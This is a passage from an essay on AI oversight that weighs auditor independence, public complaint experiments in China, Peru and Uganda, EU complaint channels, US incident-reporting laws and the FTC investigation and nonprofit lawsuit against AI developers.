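The evidence on how funding affects oversight is stronger for commercial auditors than for campaign groups and researchers. A non-profit has a financial tie to an AI company if it takes a grant from the company or, less directly, if its main donor owns shares in it. Masakhane's free OpenAI credits are one such tie, though there is no sign that they have influenced its work.

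Influence through funding would be hard to spot in a single report, because a watchdog can please a donor by writing about other subjects. Comparisons would be more informative. Duflo and colleagues cite a study by Strobl and Xia that compared ratings of the same companies by two credit rating agencies, one paid by the companies and the other by investors. The ratings differed more where the agency paid by companies probably had more business at stake. Researchers could similarly compare what funded and unfunded watchdogs publish about the same AI developer, or how one watchdog treats its funder and its funder's rivals. There may be too few such groups for a firm answer, but a rough comparison would be better than guessing from a list of donors.

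Job moves, such as those from the big laboratories to the UK's AI Security Institute, are also ties in most of the known cases. The study of supplier audits gives reason to worry about familiarity, but its evidence concerns repeated visits, which differ from having once worked for the company. The Gujarat results offer some reassurance, since the same audit firms reported more honestly when their incentives changed, so habits and friendships evidently had not fixed their behaviour permanently.

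The hope of a future job at an AI company may influence an auditor more than a past job at one. An evaluator who wants to join a laboratory in two years could hurt their chances by writing a harsh report, while someone who has left one for good may not have that worry. Requiring auditors to wait before joining a company they have audited would address this directly, but it would also make auditing a less attractive career.

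Companies can influence the rules as well as the auditors. The best-documented case is New York City's hiring law, where Groves and colleagues blamed industry lobbying for the narrow definition of a covered tool. Their interviews can't show exactly which words lobbyists changed, but the definition is public and clearly limits which tools the law covers.

Claims of capture can be much vaguer. Dougherty (2026) reports in *Pritzker signs landmark AI regulation bill that aims to mitigate risks* that Governor JB Pritzker, when he signed the Illinois law, said Congress and the president had not acted because many of them are "captive to special interests". This is a politician's accusation, not evidence of capture, though he may be right.

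A count of who took part in a consultation doesn't prove capture either. If companies send 80 of 100 responses, officials may ignore most of them, or may adopt good technical advice that happens to come from industry. Proving capture requires comparing the draft with the final text, finding out who requested each change, and judging whether it helped the public or only the companies. A government can make this comparison possible by publishing its drafts, the responses and records of its meetings. It could also pay unions and small charities to take part, since groups such as rejected job applicants usually can't afford a full-time lobbyist as a company can.

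### When company money is the only money

If auditors refused all company money and access, much of the work would not get done. An auditor who declares a tie to the company and finds a serious fault does more good than an independent one without access. Outsiders could not have read the internal transcripts of OpenAI's agents without OpenAI's permission, and small research groups may be unable to pay for the computing they need. Raji and colleagues doubted in 2022 that governments would soon have the staff to inspect AI systems by themselves.

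This is a strong argument for accepting company money, but it gives little reason to let the company control how the money is spent. A government could charge AI developers a levy and have an independent board spend it. Suppose ten developers each need an audit that costs $1 million, and the board also wants to repeat a fifth of the work as a backcheck. The levy would need to raise $12 million, or $1.2 million per developer. The companies would still pay for everything, but none of them could reward or punish a particular auditor.

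Random assignment would be harder for advanced AI than it was in Gujarat, where 42 audit firms took part in the first year. If only three auditors can examine an advanced model and one of them works for a rival developer, only two would be left for a lottery. The board could instead pick the auditor itself, for a fixed term of several years, and give a second team a smaller contract to check the auditor's work. It would have to keep the two teams independent of each other, since Duflo and colleagues warn that backcheckers may eventually collude with auditors.

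Voluntary reviews need different safeguards, because a company can decline to take part. An evaluator can ask for payment in advance, a contract that the company can't cancel over a critical finding, and the right to publish its conclusions and mark any redactions. Anthropic granted METR some of these rights. Such safeguards make a company's influence easier to detect, but they can't stop it from choosing a friendlier evaluator next time.

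### Government auditors under political pressure

A public auditor doesn't depend on fees from the company, but someone still appoints its leaders and sets its budget. A minister may want a favorable report on a welfare algorithm the government has just bought, or fear that a harsh report on an AI company will drive investment abroad. These political ties need the same test as an auditor's financial ties to a company.

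Some political influence is open and documented. President Trump reduced what officials could learn when he revoked the order on sharing AI test results. But an elected president may change policy, and the revocation isn't evidence that anyone altered a finding. Ordering a finding deleted from a report would be much more serious.

Poor work by a public body can also have causes other than pressure. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology regularly tests facial recognition software, but according to Raji and colleagues, for years it did not measure how accuracy differed between demographic groups. When it did, in 2019, it found that some systems misidentified Asian and African American people up to 100 times as often as white men. An outside audit called *Gender Shades* had already drawn attention to the problem. The institute may not have thought to measure these differences,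 or may have lacked the resources. Raji and colleagues attribute the episode to limited capacity.

The Gujarat regulator's leniency towards factories slightly over the limit is more ambiguous. It could reflect industry pressure, or a sensible decision to save closures for the worst polluters. The pattern of penalties alone can't show which, but internal messages might, or a comparison of how the regulator treated factories with and without political connections.

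An auditor can also be more honest than its reputation suggests. Olken could show that Indonesia's audit agency had reported fairly honestly only because his own engineers had filled in the same checklist. In New York, by contrast, the State Comptroller rechecked the city consumer agency's work and found it weak.

Governments could make such rechecks routine by having a second public body, or an outside group with legal access, repeat a random sample of official AI audits. The second examiner should not answer to the same minister or mayor as the first. Choosing the audits by lottery, as Brazil does when selecting municipalities to audit, would make it harder for a politician to protect a favoured agency or pursue a rival.

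## What turns a finding into a change of conduct

Even an honest audit changes nothing unless someone acts on it. New York City's consumer agency, for example, overlooked most of the potential violations that the State Comptroller's staff later found in the same hiring audits. In the deterrence condition, *s* is the chance that a finding leads to punishment, and *F* is the size of that punishment. For a company that makes or uses AI, the punishment can be bad publicity, lost customers, a lawsuit, a fine, an order to withdraw the system, or a new law.

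Publicity can stop a practice much faster than a regulator can. Rite Aid, an American pharmacy chain, used facial recognition from 2012 to 2020 to warn staff about suspected shoplifters. The news agency Reuters exposed the programme in July 2020, and the company said it had switched the cameras off. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) did not act until December 2023, when it alleged that false matches had led staff to follow or accuse innocent customers. Rite Aid accepted a five-year ban on using the technology for surveillance. Unlike the publicity, the ban prevented the company from switching the cameras back on.

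Lawsuits are also slow, but they can help people who would never sue alone. Derek Mobley, a job applicant, sued the software company Workday in 2023, alleging that its screening tools discriminated against him. A federal judge let the case proceed against Workday itself in 2024, and in 2025 allowed other applicants aged 40 and over to join the age discrimination claim. This eases the free-rider problem, because one applicant's lawsuit can help many others.

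Customers can act without waiting for a court, but they have little reason to leave a supplier over harm to other people. An employer may care about a biased hiring tool mainly because it fears a lawsuit like Mobley's.

### Publicity alone: the Gender Shades audit

The best-known test of whether publicity changes what AI companies do began with *Gender Shades*, an audit that Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru published in February 2018. They ran programs from IBM, Microsoft and the Chinese company Megvii that guess a person's sex from a photograph on pictures of 1,270 members of parliament from three African and three European countries. All three programs made far more mistakes with darker-skinned women than with lighter-skinned men.

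In *Actionable Auditing*, Raji and Buolamwini (2019) repeated the test in August 2018 and added programs from Amazon and Kairos. The table shows how often each program got the sex of darker-skinned women wrong.

| Company | Named in the first audit? | Error rate in 2017 | Error rate in August 2018 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | Yes | 20.8% | 1.5% |
| Megvii | Yes | 34.5% | 4.1% |
| IBM | Yes | 34.7% | 17.0% |
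| Kairos | No | Not tested | 22.5% |
| Amazon | No | Not tested | 31.4% |

All three companies named in the audit released new versions within seven months. Their overall error rates fell by 5.7 to 8.3 percentage points, and the largest improvement was for darker-skinned women, the group the audit had drawn attention to.

This suggests that publicity worked, but it doesn't prove it. Nobody had tested Amazon and Kairos in 2017, so their programs might have been improving just as fast without public criticism. If Amazon's error rate had been 50 percent in 2017, for example, it would have fallen by 19 points, slightly more than IBM's did. The researchers also didn't choose the named companies at random, and those companies may already have been planning an update. They also knew what kind of photographs the auditors used, so their results on this test could have improved more than their products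 did in ordinary use.

The debate over these products continued after their accuracy improved. Buolamwini (2019) cited both audits in testimony to a US House committee. In June 2020, during the protests over the police killing of George Floyd, IBM told Congress that it had stopped selling general-purpose facial recognition. Amazon suspended police use of its program for a year and later extended the suspension indefinitely. Microsoft said it would not sell facial recognition to American police departments until a federal law governed its use. In 2022, it said it would also retire the feature that guessed a person's sex.

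The audits probably contributed to these decisions, but so did the protests and years of campaigning. *Actionable Auditing Revisited* (Raji and Buolamwini, 2023) still described the real-world impact of such audits as hard to understand.

### Complaints that everyone can read

An experiment in China gives much firmer evidence about publicity, in this case aimed at officials. Buntaine, Greenstone and colleagues (2024), in *Does the Squeaky Wheel Get More Grease?*, studied 24,620 industrial plants whose sensors report their pollution every hour. The government puts the readings online, yet about a third of the plants broke a limit in 2019. Regulators and the public could already see the violations, so detection was not the main problem.

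A lottery divided the plants into three groups. For eight months in 2020, whenever a plant in one of the two treated groups broke a limit, a volunteer recruited through an environmental organisation complained about it:

- Five-sevenths of the plants faced private complaints, which went to the local regulator by direct message, website or hotline, or to the plant by phone.
- One-seventh faced public complaints, with nearly the same wording, posted on the social network Weibo and addressed to the local regulator's account.
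- One-seventh faced no complaint from the experiment.

In the 2022 working paper, 0.94 percent of the plants in the third group broke a limit on an average day. Private complaints reduced that rate by about 24 percent and public complaints by about 62 percent. Public complaints also lowered the concentration of sulphur dioxide in the plants' smoke by 12.2 percent and a common measure of water pollution by 3.7 percent. Private complaints had much smaller effects on both, which could be due to chance.

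Buntaine and colleagues then tested whether a post's popularity affected how regulators responded. They paid a marketing company to add about ten likes and shares to a random half of the Weibo posts, which otherwise got fewer than one on average. Regulators replied to 15.5 percent of the posts that were not promoted. Promotion raised the reply rate by about six percentage points and made documented inspections over 60 percent more likely.

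Other kinds of pressure had less effect. Threatening to take a private complaint to a higher level of government had no detectable effect on the regulator's response. Complaining privately to both the regulator and the plant worked no better than complaining to one of them. Local regulators told the researchers that a main aim of their work was preventing unrest over pollution, and that several directors had lost their jobs because of such unrest. A public complaint with some support probably looked more like the start of unrest than a private one did.

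Inspectors might have neglected other plants. To check, the researchers covered 95 percent of plants in some cities and 70 percent in others. In the cities with more complaints, plants that faced none did not clearly pollute more, and sulphur dioxide in the air was about 3.5 percent lower, although that estimate is significant only at the 10 percent level.

Success was easier in this setting because the sensors provided evidence that was hard to dispute, and because most large plants already had the equipment to meet the limits but sometimes switched it off to save money. An AI developer, by contrast, may have to retrain a model to remove a bias, and may not accept the test that found it.

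If ten bought "likes" can trigger an inspection, a company could buy them for complaints about its rivals, and a serious harm to an unpopular group might get no inspection.

### Ratings that save officials work

Publicity can also work without much public reaction. For *Non-Governmental Monitoring of Local Governments Increases Compliance with Central Mandates* (2019), Anderson, Buntaine and colleagues worked with a Chinese environmental group that scores cities on how well they follow national rules about publishing pollution information. A city that fully complies gets 60 points, and one that also makes the information easy to use can get up to 100.

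The researchers scored 50 cities that the group had not rated before. They published the scores of 25, chosen by lottery within pairs of similar cities, and kept the other scores secret.

| Average score | Before | After one year | After two years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Published | 39.9 | 48.8 | 53.4 |
| Kept secret | 39.8 | 41.5 | 46.3 |

Publication raised scores by about seven points. The second-year difference, with a p-value of 0.06, is less certain than the first-year difference. The researchers also picked cities that seemed likely to respond, so the effect might be smaller elsewhere.

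Anderson and colleagues found little sign that the ratings led to more social media posts or petitions. They think the ratings worked mainly by making it cheaper for higher officials to check on cities, and they explain this with a model. Let *p* be the chance that a city disobeys, *D* the cost to the central government of the resulting discontent, *e* the share of that cost it can recover by enforcing the rules, and *c* the cost of checking. Checking is worthwhile only if *p* × *e* × *D* is greater than *c*. In equilibrium, cities disobey just often enough for checking to break even:

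*p* = *c* / (*e* × *D*).

If *D* is 10, *e* is 0.5 and *c* is 2, cities disobey 40 percent of the time. If an outside group's ratings halve the cost of checking, the rate falls to 20 percent. The saving can be considerable, since scoring a city took the researchers about a week of one person's work.

In this model, the central government responds to a heavier penalty by checking less often, so the penalty doesn't reduce disobedience. In the deterrence condition, a heavier penalty always reduces disobedience because the chance of inspection stays fixed.

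Liu, Buntaine and colleagues (2025), in *Transparency by Chinese cities reduces pollution violations and improves air quality*, followed the same 50 cities for several more years. In the cities with published ratings, heavily polluting firms had 37 percent fewer days with violations, local governments carried out about 90 percent more inspections, and air pollution was 8 to 10 percent lower. They credit greater transparency, but the lottery decided which cities received a public rating, and being rated may also have made officials more careful in ways unrelated to what they published. A seven-point rise in transparency also seems small for such large effects.

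Another trial compared the effects of informing officials and informing the public. For *Citizen monitoring of waterways decreases pollution in China* (2021), Buntaine, Zhang and Hunnicutt had volunteers test the water in 80 of 160 polluted urban waterways twice a month for 15 months. A lottery decided whether the results went to local and provincial governments, to residents through posters, or to both. Reports to governments reduced pollution by about 19 percent, though the confidence interval runs from 1 to 37 percent. The posters had no detectable effect. Residents had no direct control over the waterways, and many thought cleaning them was the government's job.

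### Letters in Peru and reports in Uganda

Lagunes (2019), in *Guardians of Accountability*, studied 200 districts in Peru that were building roads, pavements, markets and other public works. Half of them, chosen by lottery, received letters from Proética, an anti-corruption civil society group, and from the Comptroller General's Office, the national audit agency. The letters said that Proética was monitoring particular projects with the agency's support. Each chosen district got four letters over 14 months, according to Kamur, in *The Oversight of Corruption and Inefficiency in Local Public Works in Peru*.

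The letters reduced the average cost of a project by about 298,000 soles ($91,000), or roughly 15 percent. Officials didn't seem to become too cautious to finish projects, completing 85 percent of them in the districts that got letters and 87 percent in the others. Kamur reports that 52 projects not mentioned in the letters cost about as much as the monitored ones in the same districts, so corruption probably hadn't just moved to them.

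It is clearer that money was saved than how much. Without statistical adjustments, the estimate rises to 455,000 soles, and an article from the Inter-American Development Bank reports a 51 percent fall. It also reports that checks on some of the projects, partly by satellite, found no visible loss of quality. But satellite images can't show thin concrete, so some of the saving could still have come from worse construction.

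Every district in the treated group got letters from both senders, so we can't tell from the experiment whether Proética's letters would have worked alone. Kamur estimates that the experiment cost no more than $130,000 and saved nearly $9 million, so the letters would have been worth sending even if the true savings were a tenth of that.

A similar idea failed in Uganda. *Combining bottom-up monitoring and top-down accountability* (Buntaine and Daniels, 2020) covers 91 villages around Bwindi National Park, which shares its tourism income with them. Each village chooses a project worth about $1,300 a year, but the money passes through district and local officials. Park officials had estimated that up to 80 percent of such funds were not spent as intended.

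Residents of 46 villages chosen by lottery received phone messages about which project the park had approved and how much money it would get. They then reported on the project's progress by phone. The researchers compiled these reports, the park's chief warden certified them, and park staff delivered them by hand to the head administrator of each district, who could discipline the officials responsible.

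The reports did not improve the projects. Inspectors found that the park had approved 75 percent of the projects carried out in these villages, compared with 88 percent in the other villages. Buntaine and Daniels tested only for an improvement, but the difference is in the opposite direction and more than twice its standard error, though it may be due to chance.

All three administrators later said they had not seen the reports, although the park had confirmation that the administrators had received them. One said an assistant had told him there was "nothing big to attend to".

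The same administrators did act when villagers complained to them directly. In one village, a local official had offered people cash instead of the goats they were due, but less than the goats were worth. The phone messages had told the villagers how much to expect, so they complained as a group and under their own names. The administrator took the official to the villagers, who pointed him out, and he was suspended and transferred. In another village, an official who had withheld about a third of the money lost his job. In a third case, the district tried to recover a missing payment from an official's salary.

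The administrators' reports had contained similar complaints about all three projects. But these cases came from interviews after the experiment ended, so they are much weaker evidence than the main result. Three complaints were also too few to raise the average across 46 villages.

### Why officials acted in some cases

| Setting | What outsiders supplied | Who received it | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
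| Chinese factories | Complaints about recorded violations | Local regulators, in public | 62% fewer violations |
| Chinese factories | The same complaints | Local regulators or the plants, in private | 24% fewer violations |
| Chinese cities | Ratings of their openness | City governments and the public | About 7 points more out of 100 |
| Chinese waterways | Water tests | Local and provincial governments | 19% less pollution |
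| Peruvian districts | Warnings of monitoring | District governments, with the audit agency's backing | Costs about 15% lower |
| Ugandan villages | Summaries of residents' reports | District administrators, in private | No improvement |

Legal power was not enough, because the Ugandan administrators had it and did nothing. They could also deny having read the reports, whereas a Chinese regulator could hardly deny seeing a complaint that other people were sharing. The waterway reports were not public, but they went to three levels of government, so local officials knew their superiors had the same figures.

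The recipients also needed a reason of their own to act. Chinese officials feared unrest and had national targets to meet, and the ratings saved higher officials some work. Peruvian mayors faced an agency that could investigate them. Ugandan administrators had less reason to act, because the projects made up a tiny part of the district budgets and the reports added to their work.

These comparisons are between countries that differ in many other ways. Only the Chinese factory experiment randomly varied how visible a complaint was, and it took place in an authoritarian state where officials have unusual reasons to fear public anger. In most of these schemes, outsiders gave officials information, which reduced the risk of the crowding out that may have occurred in Indonesia, where villagers and auditors monitored the same projects separately.

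For AI, the results suggest that a campaign group should name the company, attach a test that officials can repeat, and publish the complaint with the date it was sent. A regulator would then find it harder to say that the complaint was lost.

### Complaints about AI in Europe

In Europe, outsiders can report findings about AI through several official channels. Under Article 85 of the EU's AI Act, anyone who has grounds to think a company has broken the Act can complain to a market surveillance authority. A worker whose employer uses AI to read emotions could file such a complaint now. The authority must take the complaint into account, but the Act sets no deadline for an answer and gives the complainant no right to a decision.

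Article 77 gives public bodies that protect fundamental rights, such as equality agencies, access to the documents that the Act requires for high-risk systems. If the documents are not enough to show whether someone's rights were violated, these bodies can ask the market surveillance authority to test the system, and the authority must organise the test within a reasonable time. A union that suspects a hiring tool of bias can't demand a test itself, but it can try to persuade an equality agency to request one. The agency will have few documents to request before December 2027, when the main duties for high-risk systems begin.

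Under the Digital Services Act, national regulators can approve organisations skilled in identifying illegal content as "trusted flaggers". Online platforms must give these organisations' reports priority and decide on them without undue delay, so the company must respond, rather than an official. A flagger also has to point to particular illegal posts. The researchers who counted thousands of Grok's images had strong evidence of a general problem, but a trusted flagger reporting those images would have had to identify each one.

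Data protection law offers individuals more. If an AI system has used someone's personal data unlawfully, that person can complain to a data protection authority or authorise a non-profit group to do so. If the authority doesn't report on progress or the outcome within three months, the complainant can take the authority to court. But the complaint has to concern the use of personal data, so it wouldn't cover a chatbot that gives everyone the same dangerous advice.

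| Channel | Who can use it | Who has to respond |
|---|---|---|
| AI Act complaint | Anyone | The authority must consider it, with no deadline |
| AI Act request for a test | Public bodies that protect fundamental rights | The authority must organise the test |
| Trusted flagger's report | Approved organisations | The platform must decide promptly |
| Data protection complaint | The person affected, or a non-profit they authorise | The authority must report within three months |

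Of these four, only the data protection complaint gives an ordinary outsider an official answer that a court can enforce. Adding a similar deadline for complaints under the AI Act would be a fairly small legal change. The Ugandan results suggest that a deadline could matter a lot, although an authority could still meet it with an empty reply.

### Incident reports and whistleblowers in the United States

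California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires developers of the most advanced models to report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days. If an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must tell an appropriate authority, such as a law enforcement or public safety agency, within 24 hours. From 1 January 2027, New York's RAISE Act will require reports within 72 hours, according to a November 2026 summary by The Paypers. Both laws concern disasters, such as injuries caused by a loss of control over a model, so they don't cover a biased hiring tool or a wrongly stopped welfare payment.

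In California, members of the public can also report incidents. The Office of Emergency Services must review reports from developers but can choose whether to review those from the public, so an outsider has no right to an answer. A public report could still be useful as a cross-check, because if it describes a serious incident that the developer never reported, the state has a reason to ask why.

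The penalties are small relative to the companies' revenue. The RAISE Act covers developers with annual revenue of more than $500 million and sets a maximum fine of $1 million for a first violation. A company at that threshold takes in $1 million about every 18 hours. A developer may worry more about the report itself than about the fine, because the report can lead to an investigation or a lawsuit.

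Some findings can come only from staff. SB 53 protects employees who work on the risk of critical safety incidents if they report a serious danger, whether to California's attorney general, federal authorities or certain people inside the company. Large developers must also let staff report anonymously through an internal channel and send them monthly updates on the investigation. An engineer on another team who sees a falsified test result may not have these protections. New York relies on its general labour law, which protects employees who report a danger to public health or safety.

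European whistleblowers are better placed to get an official reply. The EU's whistleblower rules have covered violations of the AI Act since August 2026. A public authority that receives a report under these rules normally has to acknowledge it within seven days and give feedback within three months, or six in justified cases.

### The FTC investigation and the nonprofits' lawsuit

In mid-October 2026, the FTC confirmed that it had subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI over possible violations of consumer protection law, CBS News reported. The investigation had begun that summer, and the agency reportedly wanted documents on safety incidents, safeguards and privacy policies. Later in October, Axios reported that the FTC had also demanded testimony from Anthropic executives, and that people at other AI companies had received similar demands.

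The FTC is using its existing power to investigate unfair or deceptive practices. Unlike campaign groups, it can compel companies to hand over evidence before anyone has proved a violation. A deception case could be fairly simple if a company's records contradicted its public promises about safety. The FTC usually can't fine a company for a first offence of this kind, but it can obtain an order, as it did with Rite Aid, and seek fines if the company breaks it. As of early December 2026, the FTC was still gathering evidence, and a subpoena is not a finding that a company broke the law.

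On 12 November, the consumer advocacy group Public Citizen and other nonprofits filed suit in San Francisco against OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX's AI division. According to Claims Journal, they want the court to block further development of the most advanced models. The nonprofits rely on California's laws against unfair business practices and cite company leaders' warnings that AI could threaten humanity. As of early December, the court had not decided whether the claims were valid.

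The nonprofits did not need an official's permission to sue, and they asked for far more than the FTC has sought. They also face obstacles that the FTC does not. Under California's unfair competition law, a private plaintiff must have lost money or property. The state's supreme court ruled in 2023 that an organisation can meet this test if it spent money responding to the practice and that response was part of its existing mission. The nonprofits would then have to persuade a judge that building a dangerous product is an unfair business practice, and that a court rather than a legislature should stop it.

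The FTC and the nonprofits can't easily share evidence, because the FTC generally keeps what it collects confidential during an investigation. But if the lawsuit survives the companies' first attempts to have it dismissed, the nonprofits could demand the companies' internal records directly.
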